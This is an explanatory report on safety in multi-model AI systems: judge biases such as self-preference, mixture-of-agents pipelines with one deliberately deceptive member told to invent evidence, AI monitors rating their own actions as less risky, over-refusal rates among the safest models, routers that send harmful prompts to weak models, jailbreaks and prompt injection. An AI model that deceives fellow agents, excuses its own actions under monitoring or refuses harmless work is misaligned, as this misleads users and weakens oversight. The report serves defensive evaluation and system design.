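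When a panel of several judges evaluates answers, the rule for combining their verdicts matters as much for safety as the number of judges. Suppose three judges each miss 20% of unsafe answers and wrongly reject 5% of safe ones, and their errors are independent. A majority vote misses 10.4% of unsafe answers and rejects 0.7% of safe ones. If any single judge can veto an answer, the panel misses 0.8% of unsafe answers but rejects 14.3% of safe ones. Real judges share many of their errors, so a panel gains less than this under either rule.

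### Order, length and confident style

According to *Who Judges Matters* (2026), early work in 2023 found that language-model judges agreed well with people but were also biased by an answer's position, its length and whether they had written it themselves.

Ansari and colleagues shuffled the answers separately for every judge and question. They also estimated how much each position in the list shifted an answer's rank, and subtracted that amount. Their results on self-preference did not change, so order does not explain them, but this does not show that the order effect is small.

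Shuffling the answers is enough for a researcher who averages over hundreds of questions. In a live system, it only makes the error unpredictable, because each user still gets the result of one order. A more reliable method is to ask the judge twice, reversing the order the second time, and treat a changed verdict as a tie.

Doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher in a list of eight, after adjusting for the question, the judge, the model that wrote the answer and its position. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, it was associated with ranking 1.7 to 3.0 places higher, depending on how much of the conversation the judge saw. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage, since they can be more complete, and completeness was one of the grading criteria. But Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some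 judges still gave long answers high scores after the researchers had paired those answers with unrelated questions.

Bias toward a confident style is harder to assess, and its size in current judges remains unclear. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites evidence that judges respond to the sentiment of an answer, which is related to confidence but not the same. Ansari and colleagues warn that a medical answer can sound confident and still be incomplete, but they did not vary how confident the answers sounded.

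Either bias could favour an unsafe answer. In the warfarin example, the dangerous answer D gives a dose and a timetable, while the safe answer B says only to ask a doctor. A judge that rewards length and confidence would choose D over B. The same judge might choose A over D if A explained the bleeding risk at length. A preference for length therefore makes a system less safe if unsafe answers on the subject tend to be longer than safe ones. A builder can check this by comparing the lengths of safe and unsafe candidates.

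People can also write text that sways a judge's verdict, so candidates that quote outside material need extra care.

### Preference for the judge's own answers

A judge that often picks its own answers isn't necessarily biased, because its answers may be the best. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, raise this possibility and point out that subjective tasks make it hard to test. Ansari and colleagues dealt with the problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer:

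self-preference = average rank from the other seven judges − rank from the answer's own model

Rank 1 is the best, so a positive result means that the model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. All eight models' results were positive, with an average of 1.22 places. The ranks in the table are calculated from the paper's win rates and differences.

| Model | Average rank from itself | Average rank from the other judges | Self-preference |
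|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

For a selector, a judge's bias toward its own answers matters most when it moves one of them into first place. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the system would often return Sol's own answer, although the other judges ranked it in the middle. The Qwen models also favoured their own answers, but these ranked so low that the bias would seldom change the winner.

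Grades can hide a judge's bias toward its own answers. On a scale of 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra graded its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, yet it ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers. A judge that is strict with every answer can give its own a low grade and still rank it first. An auditor should therefore check which answer wins as well as the grades.

Hiding the names of the models did little to reduce self-preference. The judges in the main test did not know who had written each answer, and when the researchers added the names for 200 of the questions, self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The judges probably respond to features of the text, such as style, format or ways of reasoning. Removing the grading criteria made no clear difference, and neither did the medical specialty of the question. Self-preference was lower in the simulated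 consultations, at 0.53 to 0.62 places.

Using a different model from the same developer may not solve the problem. Judges ranked their family's two answers an average of 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, although this average includes each judge's verdict on its own answer. *Who Judges Matters* cites other work in which judges favoured models that function similarly to themselves. A judge from another family is safer, as is a panel drawn from several families. If a panel averages its ranks, a bias of 2.94 places in one judge moves the answer by 0.37 places in a panel of eight and by almost a full place in a panel of three.

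The other seven judges are an imperfect standard because they may share mistakes, and doctors had not finished their own review of the answers. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a different design. The researchers collected answers to 100 questions from 20 models and had two separate models grade them. They paired answers whose grades differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10 and measured how often each judge chose its own answer from a pair. As a baseline, they used comparisons that did not include the judge's own answers. On deliberately difficult cases, human experts agreed with the automated method 79.8% of the time about whether two answers were equally good.

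Yang and colleagues found that more capable models were often no less biased than weaker ones, and sometimes more biased, so a builder can't assume that the strongest model available is the fairest judge. Some models recognised clear differences in quality but favoured their own answers when the quality was about equal.

Having the judge compare answers on one dimension at a time, such as accuracy or clarity, reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average. Ansari and colleagues found that grading criteria made no clear difference in their medical study, but their judges graded five criteria and could ignore those grades when they ranked the answers. A builder who wants the benefit of separate criteria should probably calculate the winner from the separate verdicts instead of asking the judge for an overall choice.

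A judge can also choose its own wrong answer because it doesn't recognise the mistake. In that case, it would choose the same mistake from another model just as often, so hiding or changing the author wouldn't help. A judge that knows more about the subject would.

### Model output against human work

Self-preference also matters when the pool contains text written by people. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes the abstract of a study in which models screened résumés. With content quality held constant, the models preferred résumés they had written to those written by people, with a measured bias of 68% to 88% across the major models tested.

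Such a bias does the most harm where the human text is better, as it still is on some tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six recent models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round of the tests, described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), an Epoch designer made a clean, simple chart, while Claude Fable 5.1 made one with too much information.

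A judge's bias toward its own text could also weaken a common safeguard. Many systems keep prepared answers for sensitive subjects, as the Alexa Prize socialbots did. A judge choosing between a doctor-approved answer on warfarin and a new answer from its own model may choose the new one. Giving approved answers priority avoids that comparison.

### Whether the biases lead to unsafe choices

None of these measurements shows how often a bias made a judge choose an unsafe answer over a safe one. Yang and colleagues graded relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. Ansari and colleagues included accuracy and clinical usefulness but had no separate measure of harm. A dangerous error would lower an answer's accuracy grade only if the judge noticed it.

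The closest test concerns how models rate risk. The LessWrong post *Self attribution bias when AI monitors go easy on themselves* reports that models often rated an action they had just taken as less risky than the same action in a neutral setting. The experimenters either told the model that it had written the text or placed the text in the model's earlier turn of a conversation. The effect was strongest when the model really had produced the action. The post describes it as very unlikely that the models were deliberately covering for themselves.

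These results concern actions, such as changes to computer code, so they don't give a rate for unsafe advice. They suggest that a model should not approve its own answer in the same conversation where it wrote it. A builder can instead open a new conversation and present all the candidates in the same neutral format. That removes the cue that the model wrote one of them, but the medical study suggests that the model would still prefer familiar text.

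A builder could measure how much each bias raises the rate of unsafe choices by collecting pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request and changing one feature at a time. For example, they could reverse the order, shorten the safe answer or change which model wrote the unsafe one. Pairs in which both answers are fluent and detailed would be the most informative, because an obviously harmful answer rarely reaches the judge.

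### How mixture-of-agents merges answers

Mixture-of-agents merges answers over several layers. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, studied a version with three models in the first layer, three in the second and one aggregator at the end:

1. Each model in the first layer answers the request independently.
2. Each model in the second layer reads the request and all three answers, and writes an improved answer.
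3. The aggregator reads the request and the three second-layer answers, and writes the one that the user gets.

A ranker with dangerous answer D in its pool either returns D or rejects it. An aggregator can detect that D contradicts the other answers and leave out its advice, or even correct a mistake that every candidate made. But it can also combine A's warning about bleeding with D's dose and timetable, which would produce an answer that looks careful and still contains instructions for taking the drug.

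The layers can also hide where a claim came from. If D appears in the first layer, all three models in the second layer receive it. If each of them repeats part of D's advice, the aggregator receives three answers that agree, with no sign that they share one source. The advice then looks better supported than it is.

When a ranker returns a candidate that passed the safety filter, the user reads exactly the text that was checked. An aggregator merges the candidates into new text, so the system has to filter again. Filtering the first-layer answers is still worthwhile because it keeps some bad advice from spreading to later layers.

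### One deceptive member

Wolf and colleagues tested what happens when one of the six models that run before the aggregator deliberately misleads the others. In the first experiment, the system answered 805 general questions from AlpacaEval 2.0. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one from the preview version of that model, and the researchers reported a win rate adjusted for answer length.

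The aggregator, Llama 3.1 70B, had a win rate of 38.1% by itself. Adding six honest models before it raised the rate to 49.2%. The researchers then instructed one model in the second layer, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, to argue against the answers it read and to invent evidence if necessary. The win rate fell to 37.9%, so the other models no longer provided any benefit.

The second experiment used 500 hard multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator could not see the passage and had to rely on arguments from other models, which knew the correct option but did not state it directly. In the most severe case, each of these models had only part of the passage. Accuracy was 92.8% when all of them were honest and dropped to 44.3% with one deceptive model in the second layer. The aggregator alone, still without the passage, scored 37.9%.

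This is close to a worst case, because the aggregator had almost no way to check what it read. When every model had the whole passage, the damage from one deceptive model was much smaller:

| Aggregator | All models honest | One model argues for a wrong option | One model also attacks the correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.2% | 92.4% | 71.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 97.4% | 96.4% | 87.8% |
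| Llama 3.1 405B | 99.0% | 97.6% | 91.8% |

The researchers gave the model in the middle column a wrong answer and told it that the answer was correct, so it resembles an honest model that is mistaken. The two larger aggregators mostly coped with one such model, but did worse when the model also argued against the truth. An aggregator may therefore handle a candidate that is simply wrong about ibuprofen better than one that explains why the usual warning doesn't apply.

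Larger aggregators resisted deception better on the reading test, but not on the general questions, where one deceptive model lowered the win rate by a similar amount whatever the aggregator's size. A more capable deceptive model did more damage, lowering the win rate by 11.3 points when it had 405 billion parameters, compared with 7.0 points when it had 8 billion.

The position of the deceptive models also mattered. The 70B aggregator got 23.2% of the reading questions right with three deceptive models in the first layer and 64.2% with three in the second, even though the second layer is closer to the final answer. The deceptive models in the second layer had read truthful answers from the first, which made their own arguments less misleading. When the researchers hid those answers from them, deceptive models did more harm in the second layer than in the first.

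In another test, Wolf and colleagues removed the deceptive model's answer, which also meant losing that model's part of the passage. Accuracy was still 15 to 45 percentage points higher than with the answer left in, so the lost information did less harm than the deceptive answer.

All the models in these experiments were from 2024 or earlier, and newer aggregators may cope better. The researchers counted correct options and measured win rates, not harm to users. The experiments show that one member can steer the merged answer, but not how often an ordinary pool would produce unsafe advice.

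### Defences modelled on a Venetian election

The Republic of Venice chose its leader, the Doge, through a long series of lotteries and votes, so that no powerful family could control the result. By 1730, the procedure alternated between random selection and voting until 41 electors remained to make the final choice. Wolf and colleagues applied the same idea to the answers that reach the aggregator, in four different ways:

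- Dropout and vote runs the aggregator on different subsets of the answers and takes a majority vote over the results.
- Dropout and cluster also uses subsets, but sorts the results into two groups by similarity of meaning and merges only those in the larger group.
- Cluster and filter sorts the original answers into two groups and discards the smaller group before merging.
- Cluster and prompt discards nothing, but tells the aggregator which group each answer belongs to.

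The table shows how these defences worked against a single deceptive model in the most damaging version of each experiment.

| | Reading test, accuracy | General questions, win rate |
|---|---|---|
| All models honest | 92% | 49.2% |
| One deceptive model, no defence | 44% | 37.9% |
| Dropout and vote | 61% | – |
| Dropout and cluster | 80% | 50.1% |
| Cluster and filter | 82% | 50.2% |
| Cluster and prompt | 55% | – |

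Cluster and filter recovered about four-fifths of the lost accuracy on the reading test and all of the lost win rate. It also takes little compute, since it runs the aggregator only once. Telling the aggregator about the groups recovered less than a quarter of the lost accuracy, so a builder should remove suspicious answers rather than rely on the aggregator to discount them.

These defences assume that most of the answers are sound. When cluster and filter sorts three answers into two groups, it will normally discard the one that differs most. If two models say that ibuprofen is fine and the third warns about warfarin, the method would probably remove the warning. A system for medical questions could keep any answer that contains a warning pending another check, but this would also let some false warnings through.

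### One strong model or a diverse pool

A builder can avoid unknown models by merging several answers from one strong model, a method called Self-MoA. According to Chen, earlier work by Li and colleagues showed that this often beats merging answers from different models, because weaker models lower the quality of the pool more than their diversity raises it.

Chen's own tests show how much weaker members can lower a group's accuracy, since two weaker models can outvote a stronger one that is right. He formed every possible group of three from 15 models and took a majority vote in each. The vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member on hard questions, and 2 points less accurate on easier ones.

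The result changed when the models were about equally good. In June 2026, Chen compared Self-MoA with a diverse pool drawn from six models whose accuracy ranged from 74% to 86.5%. With three answers on each side, the diverse pool was 2.7 percentage points more accurate on average, and its lead ranged from 1.0 to 5.0 points across 60 ways of splitting the data. Repeated answers from one model were more likely to be wrong on the same questions (error correlation 0.80) than answers from different models (0.42).

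On a set of mathematics problems, where the different models' errors were more alike, the lead was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance. Chen concludes that the benefit of diversity at equal quality is supported in one setting but not yet established.

For safety, the members would need to be equally safe, not just equally accurate, and Chen did not test that. Two models can have the same accuracy while one gives dangerous medical advice more often. A builder should compare the rates of unsafe answers on sensitive requests before adding a model to the pool. Self-MoA keeps out a less safe member, but if its single model has a dangerous misconception, most of the answers will probably share it. The clustering defences can't help then, because the answers don't disagree.

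### Choosing between a judge and an aggregator

A judge suits requests where one complete answer is enough and the system's owner needs to know where it came from. The system can record which model wrote the answer and the filter's result for it. If users later report harm, the owner can check whether a safe candidate was available and compare it with the answer the judge chose.

An aggregator is more useful than a judge when each candidate contains only part of what the user needs. One answer to the warfarin question might mention the bleeding risk, another might suggest an alternative, and a third might list symptoms that need urgent care. A good merged answer would include all three, while a judge could pick only one. A strong single model can still be safer than the merged answer, as one of the medical councils showed, so the owner should test a single model too.

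Besides filtering the merged answer, the system can compare it with the candidates. It can flag a dose or instruction in the merged answer that appeared in only one of the first-layer answers, and a warning that appeared in a candidate but not in the merged answer. Another model can make this comparison, which is a narrower task than judging overall quality. If the merged answer fails, the system can return the best candidate that passed the filter.

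Asking a judge whether the merged answer is better than a candidate answer is a weaker check, because the judge is likely to favour the merged answer if it is longer, and more so if the judge also wrote it.

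## Routing each request to one of several models

A judge or an aggregator needs several answers to work with, and the system's owner pays for each one. A router sends each request to one model, so the owner pays for only one answer. The savings can be large. *RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) reports that one developer's most expensive model cost over 50 times as much as its cheapest. Mills (2026) says in *Routing is coming for the frontier AI labs* that concern about cost has driven the spread of routers. In August 2026 the payments company Stripe agreed to pay more than $8 billion for OpenRouter, a routing platform with 400 models and 8 million users.

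Cheap models are sometimes also the least safe. A router built only to save money can send them the very requests they handle worst.

### Quality weighed against cost

Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, write the usual objective of a router as

maximise λQ(R) − C(R)

where R is the routing rule, Q is the quality of the answers it leads to, C is their cost, and λ sets how much quality is worth. RouteLLM, an open-source framework, turns this into a simple rule for a pool of two models, a strong, expensive one and a weak, cheap one. For a request q, the system uses the strong model if

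P(strong wins | q) ≥ α

and the weak model otherwise. P is the predicted chance that the strong model would give the better answer. The owner sets the threshold α, and a higher α sends more requests to the weak model.

The predictions come from people's votes. On the website Chatbot Arena, users type a request, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie. Ong and colleagues started with about 80,000 votes. Any two particular models had met in fewer than 0.1% of them, so the researchers sorted the models into ten tiers by their Arena scores. They counted the top two tiers as strong and the third as weak. They then fitted the predictor so that the recorded outcomes became as likely as possible, which means maximising

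Σ log P(outcome | q)

over all the votes. To get more data, they added about 1,500 exam questions with known answers and 120,000 comparisons that GPT-4 judged, at a cost of about $700.

The training data contain each request and the winner, but not the answers. The router therefore learns which kinds of request the strong model tends to win, but not why.

Ong and colleagues built several predictors. One uses matrix factorisation, a method from film recommendation. It represents every model and every request as a list of numbers and combines the two lists into a score δ for how well that model would answer that request. The chance that the strong model wins is then

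1 / (1 + exp(δ(weak, q) − δ(strong, q)))

so equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives the strong model 73%. Another predictor is a classifier based on BERT, a small language model that reads the request and outputs a probability. A third is a causal language model, the kind that generates text, trained to output the verdict as its next token.

None of these formulas has a safety term, so safety can influence the router only if voters or GPT-4 preferred the safer answer. Even then, the routing depends on how often the strong model wins, not on how much is at stake when it does. Suppose that on questions about warfarin and painkillers, the weak model gives dangerous advice one time in ten and otherwise ties with the strong model. If voters notice the danger every time, the strong model wins 10% of the comparisons. With α at 0.5, the router sends every such question to the weak model.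 Setting α at 0.1 would prevent this, but would also send the strong model every harmless request on which it has a one-in-ten chance of doing slightly better.

Moslem and Kelleher find that most of the routers they survey add errors and costs into one score, which doesn't separate routing mistakes that waste money from those that save money but produce a wrong answer.

The standard tests don't reveal the problem either. RouteLLM cut costs by more than half on public benchmarks without a substantial loss of quality. Its main measure of quality is the share of the gap between the two models that the router recovers:

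(router's average − weak model's average) / (strong model's average − weak model's average)

If the weak model averages 60 points, the strong one 80 and the router 75, the router recovers 75% of the gap. A router can do well on this measure while sending every harmful request to the weak model if the benchmark contains few or no such requests.

### Where harmful requests went

Kassem and colleagues gave routers 50 harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection and recorded how many went to the strong model. They also gave the routers easy tasks, defined as those the weak model handles as well as the strong one. Three of the routers came from RouteLLM, and two were commercial routers on Amazon Bedrock, one choosing between Meta's Llama models and the other between Anthropic's Claude models.

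| Router | Harmful prompts sent to the strong model | Easy coding tasks sent to the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 4% | 100% |
| BERT classifier | 8% | 100% |
| Causal language model | 48% | 92% |
| Random choice | 50% | 57% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | 69.3% | 32% |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | 10% | 30% |

The three RouteLLM routers sent nearly all the easy coding tasks to the strong model, which did no better on them than the cheaper, weaker one. Two of the routers sent almost every harmful prompt to the weaker model. Kassem and colleagues conclude that the routers respond more to a request's category than to its difficulty.

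For the harmful prompts, the RouteLLM routers chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B. Mistral complied with every plain harmful prompt and GPT-4o with none, according to a language model that judged the answers. If a router sends a share s of harmful requests to the strong model, the expected number of harmful answers to 1,000 requests is

1,000 × [(1 − s) × h_w + s × h_s]

where h_w and h_s are the rates at which the weak and strong models comply. With h_w = 1 and h_s = 0, the measured shares give the following results.

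| Routing rule | Requests to the strong model | Harmful answers | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the strong model | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 500 | 500 | 1 |
| Causal language model | 480 | 520 | 1.04 |
| BERT classifier | 80 | 920 | 1.84 |
| Matrix factorisation | 40 | 960 | 1.92 |

None of the three routers did better than the coin flip. The matrix factorisation router came close to the worst possible amplification, which is 2 when there are two models.

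With only 50 prompts, these percentages are imprecise. The 4% for matrix factorisation is two prompts, and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. For the causal language model, the range is about 34% to 63%, so its result is compatible with a true share of 50%. The difference between these two routers is still much too large to be chance. The 69.3% for the router with Meta models is not a whole number of prompts out of 50, so it must come from a different number of prompts or an average over several runs.

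The same calculation doesn't work for the Amazon routers, because Kassem and colleagues report compliance only for GPT-4o and Mistral. If Anthropic's cheaper model also refused the harmful prompts, sending it 90% of them did no harm.

Kassem and colleagues presented the study at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026, but its models date from 2023 and 2024, which is also old by the standards of the field. A weak model that complies with every harmful request is an extreme case. If the weak model complied with 5% and the strong one with 1%, the matrix factorisation router would produce about 48 harmful answers to 1,000 requests, compared with 30 for a coin flip and 10 for always using the strong model. The router would still be worse than either alternative, but far fewer harmful answers would reach users than in the extreme case. The results are better evidence about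 how a router trained on preferences sorts requests than about how much harm a current system does.

Always using the strong model doesn't guarantee safety either. GPT-4o complied with 60% of the prompts when the researchers used their most effective jailbreak method.

### Why harmful prompts may drift to weak models

One hypothesis is that voters don't reward refusals. When a Chatbot Arena user asks for something harmful, the strong model may refuse while the weak one complies, and the user may vote for the weak model. The training data record this as a win for the weak model but leave out the answers, so they don't show that the losing answer was a refusal. The router then learns to send similar requests to the weak model.

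Ties could have a similar effect. If both models refuse, neither answer is better, so the strong model's recorded chance of winning is low and the rule picks the weak one. This is sensible only if the weak model in the live system also refuses. RouteLLM learns from tiers of models, so the weak model an owner uses may behave differently from those in the training data.

Kassem and colleagues did not test either explanation. They looked for training requests similar to the harmful prompts and found close matches for 45 of the 48 prompts that went to the weak model. They suggest this could be a sign of a backdoor, meaning behaviour that someone planted through the training data, but ordinary votes could produce the same pattern. Their evidence is also inconsistent, because their discussion describes the training examples that resemble AdvBench as mostly labelled in favour of the strong model,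 which would push harmful prompts towards that model.

Routers trained on the same kind of data sent between 4% and 48% of the harmful prompts to the strong model, so the training data can't be the whole explanation. The method and the threshold probably matter too. In tests on math questions, the share sent to the strong model fell from 100% to zero as the threshold rose from 0.6 to 0.8.

A researcher could test the refusal hypothesis by collecting votes on harmful requests where one model refused and the other complied, and counting how often each answer won. Retraining the router with those votes reversed would show how much of the drift the votes cause.

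### Routing collapse

Routers can also make the opposite mistake and overuse the strong model. In February 2026, Lai and Ye named one such fault "routing collapse". It affects routers that predict a quality score for each model. As the owner allows more spending per request, these routers choose the most expensive model more often, even where a cheaper one would do as well. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (Lai, Chen and Ye, 2026), a November revision of their paper, measures the effect and looks for its cause.

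On RouterBench, a benchmark with 11 models, several routers sent nearly every request to GPT-4 when the budget was generous. A perfect selector that chose the cheapest of the equally good models for each request would have used GPT-4 less than 20% of the time. The routers overused GPT-4 even on the requests they had been trained on, so unfamiliar requests don't explain the problem.

Their explanation starts with ties. For 94.7% of RouterBench requests, at least two models with different prices did equally well. The router's scores then decide which of them serves the request, and Lai and colleagues split each score into two parts:

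score of model i on request x = average score of model i + adjustment for request x

A model that is better overall keeps its higher average even when the models tie on a particular request. When two models were equally good on a request, one type of router preferred the more expensive one 97.6% of the time. This rose to 98.6% when the router used only the averages, and fell to roughly 50%, the rate expected by chance, when it used only the adjustments. A larger budget makes the expensive model available but doesn't create the preference for it.

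EquiRouter learns to rank the models for each request. It puts the better model first when the models differ in quality and the cheaper one first when their quality is about the same. This improved cost efficiency on four benchmarks.

Collapse wastes money, but it can reduce harm if the most expensive model is also the safest. Correcting it moves requests back to cheap models, and two models can tie on a benchmark even though one is more likely to give dangerous advice. An owner who adopts a rule like EquiRouter's should therefore choose by price only when the models are also about equally safe.

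A router can collapse to the strong model on ordinary requests and still send harmful ones to a weaker model. The RouteLLM routers overused the strong model for code and underused it for harmful prompts at the same thresholds. An owner therefore can't conclude from a large bill for the strong model that harmful requests are reaching it.

### What the routers of late 2026 score

Cloudflare released a router in September 2026. *Cut your AI spend with AI Gateway's Auto Router* (2026) describes how a classifier estimates a request's complexity and how the router chooses a model by balancing expected quality against token cost. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Adds Auto Router to AI Gateway* (2026), the classifier scores complexity, ambiguity, stakes and dependence on context. In Cloudflare's own benchmark, the router's success rate was ten percentage points below that of Claude Opus 5.5, at a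 third of the cost.

Scoring stakes, which RouteLLM doesn't do, could let a router distinguish the warfarin question from an equally simple one about cooking rice. But a high stakes score improves safety only if the router then sends the request to a safer model, and the model that does best on hard tasks doesn't necessarily give the least dangerous advice. An average success rate also doesn't show whether the extra failures were on low-stakes requests.

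The router in Microsoft's Foundry platform is a small model trained on hundreds of thousands of examples. Microsoft says the router estimates which model in the pool will give the best result for a prompt. Microsoft's list of training tasks includes question answering, code, mathematics, summaries and agent work, but not harmful or sensitive requests. The owner picks one of three modes: Balanced (the default) weighs quality against cost, Cost favours cheap models, and Quality picks the best model whatever its price. Microsoft recommends Quality for "critical outputs", but the mode applies to a whole deployment, so an owner who wants it only for medical questions needs a separate deployment and a way to recognise those questions.

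Images don't affect which model Foundry's router chooses, according to InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026). If someone photographs a warfarin packet and types "can I take ibuprofen with this?", the router chooses a model without the most important fact, which is that the other drug is warfarin.

Microsoft documents several controls that an owner can use for safety:

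- One content filter covers everything that passes to and from the router. Microsoft tells owners not to set filters for each model.
- The owner can restrict the router to a chosen subset of models, which Microsoft recommends using as a "compliance gate" after a security team has approved them.
- A company-wide policy can limit which models its developers may include.
- Every response names the model that wrote it, so the owner can check where requests went.

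The shared filter helps but doesn't make up for poor routing. If it caught 90% of harmful answers, 96 of the 960 from matrix factorisation would still get through, compared with 50 from the coin flip.

The subset matters because the default pool changes. In the summer of 2026, Microsoft added Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 models and removed four others. Customers on the default settings got these changes automatically. A later version of the catalogue adds models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Anthropic, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. The cloud engineer Christos Panagiotidis, quoted in InfoQ, warns that a new model can change refusal behaviour and failure patterns even though the application's code keeps working. He recommends testing before and after each change of the pool, as with an update to any other software component. Microsoft's published test tools measure quality, cost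 and latency, so the owner has to add a safety test.

Cloudflare gave its customers a similar control in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *AI Gateway Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects Cloudflare's announcements. Customers can define a pool of models under one name and let the router choose among them, or have it try models in a fixed order, moving to the next one when a request fails. The last model on the list should be safe too, since it will serve users whenever the others are down.

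### Stakes in a long session

An AI agent may work through dozens of steps, and the latest message often reveals little about what is at stake. Suppose a patient tells an agent at the start of a session that they take warfarin, and thirty messages later writes "order my usual painkiller". The last message looks like a simple shopping request on its own. InfoQ reports that practitioners have questioned how Cloudflare's estimate of stakes would work over a long session.

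LiteLLM, an open-source tool for connecting applications to models, documents how its own router can misjudge a short reply. A user asks for a plan to redesign a software component and then replies "Yes, go ahead". A classifier that reads only the current message may rate this as simple, although the user is approving a large piece of work. LiteLLM now lets owners include earlier messages, but only when a language model does the classifying. Microsoft's router reads the whole conversation, though Microsoft says the latest user message carries the most information for routing.

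Showing the classifier more of the conversation helps only if it can identify which earlier detail matters. The owner can also decide how long an estimate applies. LiteLLM, for example, has a session-affinity setting meant to keep a conversation with the same model. This prevents a short message from moving a serious conversation to a weak model, but if the session began with a greeting, it could also keep the conversation on the weak model when the subject turns serious.

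A safer rule is to let a session move up to a stronger model but never down. Suppose 20 messages in a row are high-stakes and the classifier misses each one with an independent probability of 5%. If the system routes every message afresh, the chance that at least one goes to the weak model is 64%. If the session never moves down, this happens only when the classifier misses the first of them, a 5% chance. Real errors are less independent, since one vague message may follow another. The rule also costs more, because the session stays on the expensive model after the high-stakes part is over.

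Some dangers appear only after the router has chosen a model. Bhatti and Vaddina studied prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in the web pages, emails or files an agent reads. Using AgentDojo, a benchmark for such attacks, they calculated that a perfect router that had to pick a model before the task began would have reduced harmful outcomes by at most two percentage points. One model in the benchmark already resisted nearly all the attacks, so routing could add little. For agents of this kind, which models are in the pool and what the agent is allowed to do probably matter more than routing.

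### A safety floor, a check and a safety term

The most reliable protection is a safety floor, a minimum standard that every model must meet before it joins the pool. For example, Mistral could be replaced in the RouteLLM tests with a cheap model that answers at most 2% of harmful requests. If the strong model also met this standard, the router would produce at most 40 harmful answers to 1,000 such requests, even if it always picked the model that was about to fail. The limit is the sum of the two models' rates because they may fail on different requests. With the original pool, the matrix factorisation router produced 960 harmful answers.

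The floor works even if the router doesn't recognise a dangerous request, but it covers only the kinds of request the owner has tested. A model that refuses to help with weapons may still give bad advice about medicines, so each sensitive subject needs its own test. To show with 95% confidence that a model's rate of harmful answers is below 2%, the owner must test it on about 150 requests and find no harmful answers. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to 50 plain prompts, which shows only that its rate was below about 6%.

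Models that rarely do harm may also refuse too often. In a pool of 44 models, Bhatti and Vaddina found that the model with the lowest rate of harm refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model. The floor should therefore also limit unnecessary refusals.

A cheap model that falls below the safety floor may meet it once a defence is added. On one family of prompt injections, the strongest defence Bhatti and Vaddina examined cut GPT-4o's rate of harmful outcomes from 47.7% to 6.8%. They recommend treating each combination of model and defence as a separate member of the pool.

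Another option is to check each request before routing it. Bhatti and Vaddina mention an open-source router, vLLM Semantic Router, that screens requests for jailbreaks and personal data before it dispatches them. Suppose a system receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and its check catches 95% of the harmful ones while wrongly flagging 4% of the rest. The check misses 50 harmful requests, of which matrix factorisation would send 48 to the weak model, and flags about 40,000 harmless ones. Refusing those would make the system much less useful, so the owner would do better to send everything flagged to the safest model, as ChatGPT does with some sensitive conversations. This would shift at most about 4% of all requests to that model.

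Such a check has to cover high stakes as well as bad intent. The person asking about warfarin and ibuprofen means no harm, so a jailbreak detector would let the question through. Text added to a request can also change which model a router chooses. *RerouteGuard* (2026) reports a filter that detected such additions with 100% accuracy and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of normal requests.

The owner can also put safety into the objective itself:

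maximise λQ(R) − C(R) − μH(R)

where H is the predicted rate of harmful answers and μ is the price the owner puts on one. Suppose that two models are equally good, the strong one costs 2 cents more per request, and the owner counts a harmful answer as a loss of $100. The strong model is then worth its price whenever it lowers the chance of harm by more than 1 in 5,000. That is a sensible rule, but it needs a predictor that can detect very small differences in risk.

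Current predictors are much less precise than that. Bhatti and Vaddina trained the harm predictor for their routers on results from 44 models. They tested whether it rated a request that a model had answered harmfully as riskier than one that the model had not. It did so 86% of the time when it had trained on the same categories of harm, but only 65% of the time for new categories, where guessing would give 50%. With familiar categories, routing by predicted harm produced fewer harmful answers than the best fixed model. With new categories, the tuned router usually sent every request to a single model, the one an owner would have picked from the training results.

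| Measure | What it depends on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Safety floor | Tests of every model, repeated when the pool changes | Harm on subjects that the tests left out |
| Check before dispatch | Recognising a sensitive request | Missed requests still go to whichever model is cheapest |
| Safety term | Predicting each model's risk on each request | Poor predictions for new kinds of harm; savings that outweigh a small risk |

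An owner can combine all three, but should start with the floor, because it limits the damage when a check or a prediction fails. The floor may reduce the savings by excluding the cheapest models. Before building a router, the owner should work out the cost of sending every request to the cheapest model that meets the floor. If that model is good enough for most requests, a router may save little more.

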